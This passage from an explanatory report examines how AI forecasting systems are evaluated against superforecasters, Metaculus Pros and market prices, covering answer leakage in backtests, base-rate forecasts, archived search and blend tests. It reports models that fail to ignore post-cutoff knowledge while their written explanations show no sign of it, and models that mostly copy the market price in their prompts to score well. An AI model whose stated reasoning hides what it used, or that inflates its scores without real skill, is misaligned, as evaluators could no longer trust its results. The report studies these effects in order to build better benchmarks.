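Researchers can also try many designs on the same resolved questions. Alur and colleagues compared search services, ways of combining forecasts and statistical corrections on the 498 questions. A simple average of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, worse than the superforecasters, and using the supervisor and the correction together lowered the score to 0.1076. Alur and colleagues took the correction's factor, √3, from earlier theoretical work to avoid tailoring it to the benchmark. When they fitted the correction on Halawi's dataset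 instead, the score was 0.1104, barely better than the superforecasters' score.

The results on the 64 live markets are the best protected because no information from the future could leak into them. But 64 markets are too few to distinguish the AI's performance from the market price's. Without search, the system scored 0.3609 on these markets, worse than answering 50% every time.

### Telling a model to forget

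Researchers could use far more questions if models followed instructions to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 resolved Metaculus questions. Of these, 201 had resolved before all the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the answers could have been in every model's training data. The other 276 had resolved after all the cutoffs. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If they had followed this instruction, they should have scored about equally well on both groups.

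The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage. Human forecasters on Metaculus found the two groups almost equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

Models trained to reason at length were worse at following the instruction to forget. Their remaining gap in Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.064 for the other models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the gaps to 0.097 and 0.067. Yet an automated check found no later information in 98.8% of the reasoning models' written explanations, so reading the explanations is a poor way to detect leakage.

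Some leaks were obvious. When Li and colleagues asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited information about ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments that it should not have had. It gave 67% on a similar question whose answer it could not have seen, whether a country would sign the Artemis Accords on space exploration in June 2025. It based that forecast on the rate of past signings, but no country signed.

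### Measuring and subtracting the leak

A gap in a model's scores between questions before and after its cutoff can reflect legitimate knowledge as well as leakage, because a model knows more about the world close to its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd, and the usual check would have counted this as leakage.

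They prove that no number of scored questions can solve this alone. Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Without leaked answers, it might still score 0.15, or it might score 0.20, with leakage accounting for the 0.05 difference. Scoring more questions makes the 0.15 more precise but doesn't separate skill from leakage. Even a model that scores equally well on questions from before and after its cutoff could have benefited from leakage.

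They offer two ways to get the missing information. The first looks for a sudden jump in the loss at the cutoff date, since real skill should change gradually while memory of outcomes stops there. This measures leakage only near the cutoff. The second uses a control, such as an older model from the same family that could not have seen any of the answers. Suppose the tested model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.21 on questions from after it, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same two groups. The control's change of 0.03 estimates the effect of timing. Subtracting it from the tested model's change of 0.06 leaves 0.03 for leakage, so the tested model's adjusted score before the cutoff is 0.18. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, this method overestimates leakage.

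Zhang and Stadie tested the methods by training pairs of models and planting leaked answers in one of each pair. The methods detected the leaks, tracked their size and detected no leaks in the clean models. When applied to leading models, the methods found one sign of leakage at a cutoff. They found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple comparison, though the test could have missed small leaks.

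The method works for any loss with an upper limit, so it applies to log loss with a floor on the probabilities. A researcher would add the estimated effect of the leak back to the AI's loss before subtracting the human team's loss.

Li and colleagues' results fit leakage better than recency alone, because each model's Brier score worsened abruptly around its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's score rose by about 0.13 around September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 around January 2025. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, but the two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

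Memory of outcomes does not always improve forecasts measurably. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2% in that quarter. For comparison, they used models whose training text ended before the quarter. Chance would be 0.5 on their measure, but models that could not know the outcomes scored up to 0.64 by guessing from general patterns over time. Six of seven modern models beat a comparison model by more than chance would explain. When the researchers used the models to help estimate current growth, however, the benefit of that memory was only a few percent, which was too small to detect, since the smallest detectable effect was 9% to 13%.

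### Archived search for past dates

Instead of correcting a leaky backtest, researchers can try to limit a forecaster to the information available on the forecast date. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, uses a date filter on the search engine, a language model that screens each result, date limits on data sources, and a block on websites that would show the answer. A second model still found later information in 1.5% of the results that got through. The date limits do not help when a source has revised its old figures. On 400 ForecastBench questions, his system beat a baseline of market prices and historical frequencies overall, but its advantage on the market questions was not significant.

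*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) builds an archive for a forecast date of 1 July 2026. The archive holds about 20 million news pages that a web crawler captured before that date, along with the last version of each of 684 Wikipedia articles from before it. Its search ranks pages using only text from the archive, so the order of results gives no hint about later events. BTF-2, FutureSearch's previous benchmark, instead runs a live Google search and drops the pages it has not stored, so later events can still affect the order.

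Because an archive misses many pages, Wang and colleagues added live web search and used a language model to screen the results. The model is given each page but neither the question nor the answer, so it cannot favour pages that point towards the outcome. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. When the team reran the screen on 3,087 pages with more reasoning effort, it found information from after the forecast date in only 14 pages that had passed the first time.

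Eight models forecast 287 questions, and search improved every model's score. On the small sample of 54 questions linked to the prediction market Polymarket, the leading systems scored about as well as the market price, and the best three scored slightly better. Without search, the best model scored 55 on the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, so the models probably did not remember the answers. The team only partly prevented leaks through question selection, because it could see the outcomes when it wrote some of the questions.

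FutureSearch tested more directly for memorized outcomes in BTF-3, where Claude Opus 5 was the best single model, scoring 0.120. Its training cutoff was May 2026, the same month as some of the forecast dates. FutureSearch asked it about five prominent events from that month, including who won the Eurovision Song Contest and the Kentucky Derby, and it got none right. It also made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and its lead was no larger on questions that resolved soon after its cutoff. Given Zhang and Stadie's proof, the last check is weak evidence on its own, but the failed recall test supports FutureSearch's view that the model had not seen the outcomes. FutureSearch does not rule out that more recent background knowledge helped the model.

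### Claims from backtests and from live questions

The main claims that AI has matched or passed human forecasters rest on different kinds of evidence.

| AI compared with | Source | When the AI forecast | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | Schoenegger and colleagues | Live | 31 |
| Human crowd | Lu | Backtest | None |
| Superforecasters | Alur and colleagues | Backtest | 498 in the main set |
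| Market prices | Alur and colleagues | Live | 64 |
| Market prices | Wang and colleagues | Backtest | 54 |
| Superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026 | Live | None for the leading systems |
| Metaculus Pros | Wilson, summer 2026 | Live | One season's set |

The near-tie with the Pros therefore does not depend on any of the leaks described here. The ForecastBench claim does not depend on them either, although the two sides answered different questions. The AIA Forecaster claim compares the two sides on the same questions, but the AI answered them after the events.

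A good backtest result can carry over to live questions. FutureSearch's combination of several agents leads BTF-3, and the company's bot came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, less than 20 points behind the winner, which scored 5,803. FutureSearch's best entry on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard ranks 19th of 506.

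## Base rates and copied market prices

An AI can score well without leaked answers or insight into particular questions by giving each question the base rate for its type or by repeating a market price. Whether regret reveals this depends on the comparator.

### What a constant forecast scores

In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 67% of the binary questions resolved No. A program that answered 33% every time, without reading the questions, would have had an average log loss of 0.634, compared with 0.693 for answering 50%. The program could have come close without knowing the tournament's exact rate in advance. About 70% of questions on Metaculus's main site resolve No, and answering 30% to every tournament question would have given a log loss of 0.636.

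A constant forecast does better when outcomes are more lopsided. If 95% of questions resolve No, always forecasting 5% gives a log loss of 0.199, the same as assigning 82% to the actual outcome every time. Sorting questions by type also helps. Suppose 95% of one half of a question set resolves No, but only 39% of the other half does. Overall, 67% of the questions resolve No, but a program that forecasts 5% for the first half and 61% for the second has a log loss of 0.434.

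Language models without search may do little better than a constant forecast. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On the questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of two Qwen models scored 0.210, not significantly better than the constant, and the smaller one scored 0.234, significantly worse. Part of the Claude models' lead could come from memory, because three of the four have training cutoffs after 30 June 2025. The constant also had a slight advantage, because the researchers calculated it from the outcomes.

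### What regret against experts corrects

A forecaster who knows only the base rate will have positive expected regret against experts, who know the base rate and can also tell which events are more likely. Suppose the Pros can tell that ten of 100 events have a 41% chance each and the other 90 have a 1% chance each, so that five events are expected to happen. The Pros' expected log loss is 0.118 per question. A constant forecast of 5% has an expected loss of 0.199, which looks excellent in isolation, but its regret is 0.080 per question, or 8.0 nats over all 100 questions.

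The correction fails when forecasters can know little beyond the base rate. If each of the 100 events had a 5% chance and nobody could tell them apart, a constant 5% would be the best possible forecast. An AI that gave it would have zero regret against the Pros, but that would not be evidence of judgment.

Sport is fairly close to this case, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets predicted sports results only about 3% more accurately than a simple statistical model. The market's Brier score was 0.04 better than answering 50% every time, while the Pros' score on Metaculus questions is 0.13 better. An AI that scored halfway between answering 50% and the best forecasts would therefore be 0.065 behind the Pros on Metaculus, but only 0.02 behind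 the market in sport. The gap in sport is smaller than the 0.026 gap between the best model and the superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2024.

Adding questions on which the AI and the superforecasters both give the base rate shrinks the average gap between them. Suppose an AI's regret averages 0.10 nats on 20 questions that reward insight and zero on 80 base-rate questions. Its average over all 100 is 0.02 nats, which looks close to parity. Its cumulative regret is 2 nats with or without the 80, which is a good reason to publish the total alongside the average.

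### Questions generated from time series

ForecastBench's dataset questions are the clearest case where base rates matter. One from September 2025 gave the current value of a Cleveland Fed measure of expected inflation and asked whether it would be higher a year later. A forecaster can answer by counting how often the series has risen over a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute thinks language models may have an advantage on this kind of task. An AI may beat superforecasters on these questions by doing more arithmetic, which is little evidence of how well it would forecast a coup or a merger.

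In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) forecast 520 such questions from five databases without a language model, by averaging standard time-series methods such as assuming that the latest value will persist. After calibration, the average had a Brier score of 0.174, well ahead of the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Blending in the forecasts of four language models improved it only to 0.169.

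The results varied by database. On 214 questions about US economic data, the blend improved the score from 0.168 to 0.160, so the language models contributed something. On 95 questions from Yahoo Finance, the program scored 0.2418 and the blend 0.2415, both barely better than a coin flip. Nearly any sensible forecaster would match the experts on questions like these. A time-series program is therefore a useful extra comparator for dataset questions. If an AI beats the superforecasters but not the program, its lead probably comes from time-series statistics.

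### Repeating the market price

If an AI submits the market price on every question, its regret against a human team equals the market's cumulative log loss minus the team's, a difference that may be small.

Some models almost exactly copied the market prices in their ForecastBench prompts. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. The copying also obscured how fast the models were improving. On market questions, the best Brier scores improved by 0.015 a year among models that had the price, and by 0.036 a year among models that did not.

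Copying the market price was a good strategy because few models could beat it. Vaticinus Research calculates that in the July 2024 round, the price had a Brier score of 0.069 on the market questions, better than all 130 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-4o came closest, with 0.100. Its prompt included the price, as did 14 of the top 15.

Dominus estimated how much seeing the market price improves a model's forecasts, using ForecastBench's own runs of its standard models on the same questions with and without the price. The median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments to the price mostly made it less accurate.

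A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. Many market questions have prices near 0% or 100%, where independent forecasters would also agree. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." An AI can also look up the price. According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US interest rate decisions and found that it did as well as the market. According to the system's explanation for one meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

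Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% probability while market prices were in the low 90s. Against a price of 92%, that forecast gains 0.083 nats. If the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged, the forecast's log loss would have been infinite. One meeting is weak evidence that the superforecasters' extra confidence was justified.

### 527 entries against the price

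In August 2026, Dominus tested whether any of the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions had beaten the market price. For each entry, Dominus randomly resampled its questions 2,000 times to see how much its average lead or deficit against the price could vary by luck. Because there were so many tests, Dominus applied a correction that keeps false positives to about 5% of the entries flagged as significant. After this, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

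Before the correction, Cassi AI's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (p = 0.017) were significantly ahead of the price. Among the 90 or so entries that were not clearly worse than the price, luck alone would make about two look this good. Dominus argues that both results still deserve attention because other people had named these two forecasters before the analysis. That argument is fair for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human baseline from the start, but weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high score on largely the same questions.

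The test was also harder than matching the price in the prompt, because ForecastBench scores against a price ten days newer. Over 3,175 questions, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. An AI that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the market, a larger gap than the one between Cassi and the superforecasters. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard did not beat even the older price.

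The analysis shows that a high place on the market leaderboard is weak evidence of independent forecasting skill. It leaves open whether AI can beat markets, because many of the 527 entries are old models or models with basic prompts, and a small lead would not be statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests on so few questions.

### What models add beyond the price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. To measure this information, Vaticinus Research fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns inputs into a probability, to the outcomes of a set of questions. It does this first with only the market price as input, then with both the price and the AI's forecast. The reduction in average log loss, measured in nats, estimates how much information the AI's forecast adds.

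Even a useless forecast improves the fit a little, because the regression can pick up coincidences in the data. With N questions, this false gain averages about 1/(2N) nats per question, which is 0.002 for a model with 256 questions and 0.018 for a person with 28. Vaticinus Research subtracted it from both groups' results.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 25 rounds, 2024–2026 | 0.0046 nats | 0.0012 nats |
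| Individual superforecasters, July 2024 round | 0.109 nats | 0.091 nats |

The models' contribution did not rise between 2024 and 2026, and if anything fell slightly, although the models in later rounds were much more capable. Vaticinus Research also checked the models' July 2024 figure by fitting the regression on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half, and again got a result of about zero.

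The human figure is much less certain. It comes from a single round in which 23 superforecasters answered 56 market questions between them. When Vaticinus Research compared both groups on those 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.087 nats more than the models, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177. Each superforecaster had answered too few questions for the split-half check, and the 1/(2N) correction is least reliable in small samples. The headline ratio of about 75 to 1 is also fragile because its denominator, the models' figure, is nearly zero. A change of 0.001 nats in that figure could nearly halve the ratio or raise it several times over.

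The age of the price may also have made the superforecasters look better than they were. The price Vaticinus Research used had a Brier score of 0.131 on the human questions, while Dominus obtained 0.100 on nearly the same set using the price on the day forecasts were due. Vaticinus Research's price was therefore probably older, and some of the superforecasters' information may have been news that the market absorbed after that price was recorded.

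The comparison is also partly between people who could research a question for days and models that ran on fixed prompts. Systems from outside teams, which often search the web, added 0.0040 nats on average, but most of that gain disappears without their best round. Vaticinus Research hypothesizes that research adds information and larger models alone do not. It builds forecasting systems, so it may have an interest in that conclusion, but it used public data and released its code.

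### When AI improves a blend

An experiment by Alur and colleagues supports the idea that search matters. They ran their system on ForecastBench's 76 market questions with and without search, and with and without the market price. They blocked the main prediction-market websites so that the system could not look up the price. The table gives the Brier scores. The market price alone scored 0.096.

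| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| With search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Without search, the model was less accurate than the market price, even when it was given that price. With search, it beat the price without seeing it and did better still when it also had the price. Its research and the price therefore each seem to contain information that the other lacks. On the larger set of actively traded markets, the system was less accurate than the price, but a blend of the two still beat the price alone. However, these were backtests, and leaked answers could produce the same results as information that the market lacked.

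Tiwari and colleagues explain when a weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one. Let g be the market price, f the AI's forecast and y the outcome (0 or 1). A blend moves the price a fraction λ of the way towards the AI's forecast, giving g + λ(f − g). The value of λ that gives the best average Brier score is

λ = average of (f − g)(y − g) / average of (f − g)².

The top line is positive if the AI tends to differ from the price in the direction of the truth. Suppose the price is 70% on many questions where the true probability is 60%, and the AI says 40%. The AI is 20 points off and the market only 10, but the best λ is one third, which gives a blend of 60%.

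They tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four open models, which had no access to search or the market price. For each question, they set the blend's weights using only questions that had already resolved. The existing forecast came from a market, a crowd or a time-series program, and the best single model's Brier score was 25% worse. Even so, the blend was 3.35% better than the existing forecast, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%.

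Most of this gain came from markets and crowds with few participants. The Brier score improved by only 0.0004 on Polymarket, which could be chance, but by 0.0037 on Manifold, a smaller market, and by 0.0048 on INFER, a crowd forecasting platform. The models' total weight in the blend averaged 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Vaticinus Research likewise found that models add almost nothing to prices in active markets.

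Seeing the price also made the models less useful in a blend. When the prompt included the price, the gain from blending fell from 0.0015 to 0.0007, presumably because the models moved towards it and gave up some of their independent information. Leaderboards score each entry alone, so an entry that copies the price scores better even though it adds less to a blend.

The gain is still uncertain. On 1,173 later questions that the researchers had set aside, the blend was 0.0023 better, but the interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero. The models also made their forecasts after the events had happened. The researchers required each model's training cutoff to be at least 31 days before the forecast date, but they can't rule out that information about the outcomes leaked into the forecasts.

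### Trading profits as evidence

An AI with information that market prices don't reflect should be able to make money by trading. One founder of an AI forecasting company told Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes both, but reports no trading records that would let readers check the claims.

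The first claim implies a growth factor of about 57,000, whose natural logarithm is 10.95. For a trader who follows the Kelly rule and pays no fees, that is a cumulative regret of −10.95 nats against the market. Over 1,000 successive bets, the lead is only 0.011 nats per bet, so the profit does not require remarkable forecasts.

The founders who talk about their results are the ones who did well, since few people with a losing bot will mention it to a journalist. More than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 US midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. This selection matters less when the claimed gain is larger. A trader with no edge has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money 57,000 times, by the same argument that limits an AI's lucky lead over an oracle, so luck could explain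 the Kalshi profit only if tens of thousands of people had tried something equally bold. A gain of 25% is much weaker evidence, because a trader with no edge can have up to an 80% chance of being that far ahead at some point.

Even a genuine profit measures something different from regret on a fixed set of questions. A trader can bet only where the price looks wrong, while a tournament entrant has to answer every question. A trader can also profit from speed. Alexander points out that software can check hundreds of markets a week and act before others correct a stale price. The Kalshi founder did not expect to repeat his result, because his system had already taken the easiest profits and rival bots were now competing for the rest. His profit is therefore evidence that an AI found many mispriced contracts, some of them probably in thin markets, not that it forecasts better than the market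 or a team of experts on a typical question.

### Checks for a benchmark

A benchmark can expose both shortcuts by publishing regret against several comparators and then testing a blend. In the invented example below, one AI copies the market price and the other does its own research. The average log loss is 0.634 for a constant base rate, 0.420 for the market price and 0.400 for the human team.

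| | Copier | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Regret against the constant base rate | −0.214 | −0.184 |
| Regret against the market price | 0 | 0.030 |
| Regret against the human team | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Regret of a half-and-half blend with the price, against the price | 0 | −0.010 |

The copier is ahead by 0.030 in each of the first four rows, since changing the comparator cannot change the ranking. Those rows are useful because they show how much forecasters could gain from information. If the human team had beaten the constant by only 0.01, matching the team would be weak evidence of skill. Only the last row shows that the researcher has information that is missing from the market price.

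The constant base-rate forecast should come from earlier seasons, because nobody knows the current season's base rate in advance, and each type of question should have its own constant. The market price should date from the moment the AI made its forecast. For the blend test, the AI should forecast without seeing the price, and the organisers should fix the weights beforehand or estimate them from earlier questions, because weights chosen after seeing the outcomes will almost always appear to help. A Bayesian mixture is unsuitable for this test because it can never beat the better of the two forecasters.

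Log loss also allows a quick check, without fitting weights, of whether an AI could improve on the market price. The check takes the AI's probability for each actual outcome, divides it by the market's, and averages these ratios across questions. If the average is more than 1, blending a small weight on the AI's forecasts into the market's would have lowered the log loss. Suppose the market gave the actual outcomes of two questions 40% and 50%, and the AI gave them 80% and 20%. The AI did worse than the market, with a total regret of 0.223 nats. But the ratios are 2 and 0.4, which average 1.2, and a half-and-half blend gives the outcomes 60% and 35% and beats the market by 0.049 nats. If the price were always the true probability, the ratios would average 1 in the long run, and no AI could improve on it. The same check can be run with the human team's probabilities in place of the market's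 to test whether the AI would improve the team's forecasts.

Blend tests need large samples because the gains are small. With as much noise as in Tiwari and colleagues' later test, a blend test would need about 3,300 questions to reliably detect an improvement of 0.0023 in Brier score. With the 99 shared questions in one Metaculus season, it could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.013 or more.
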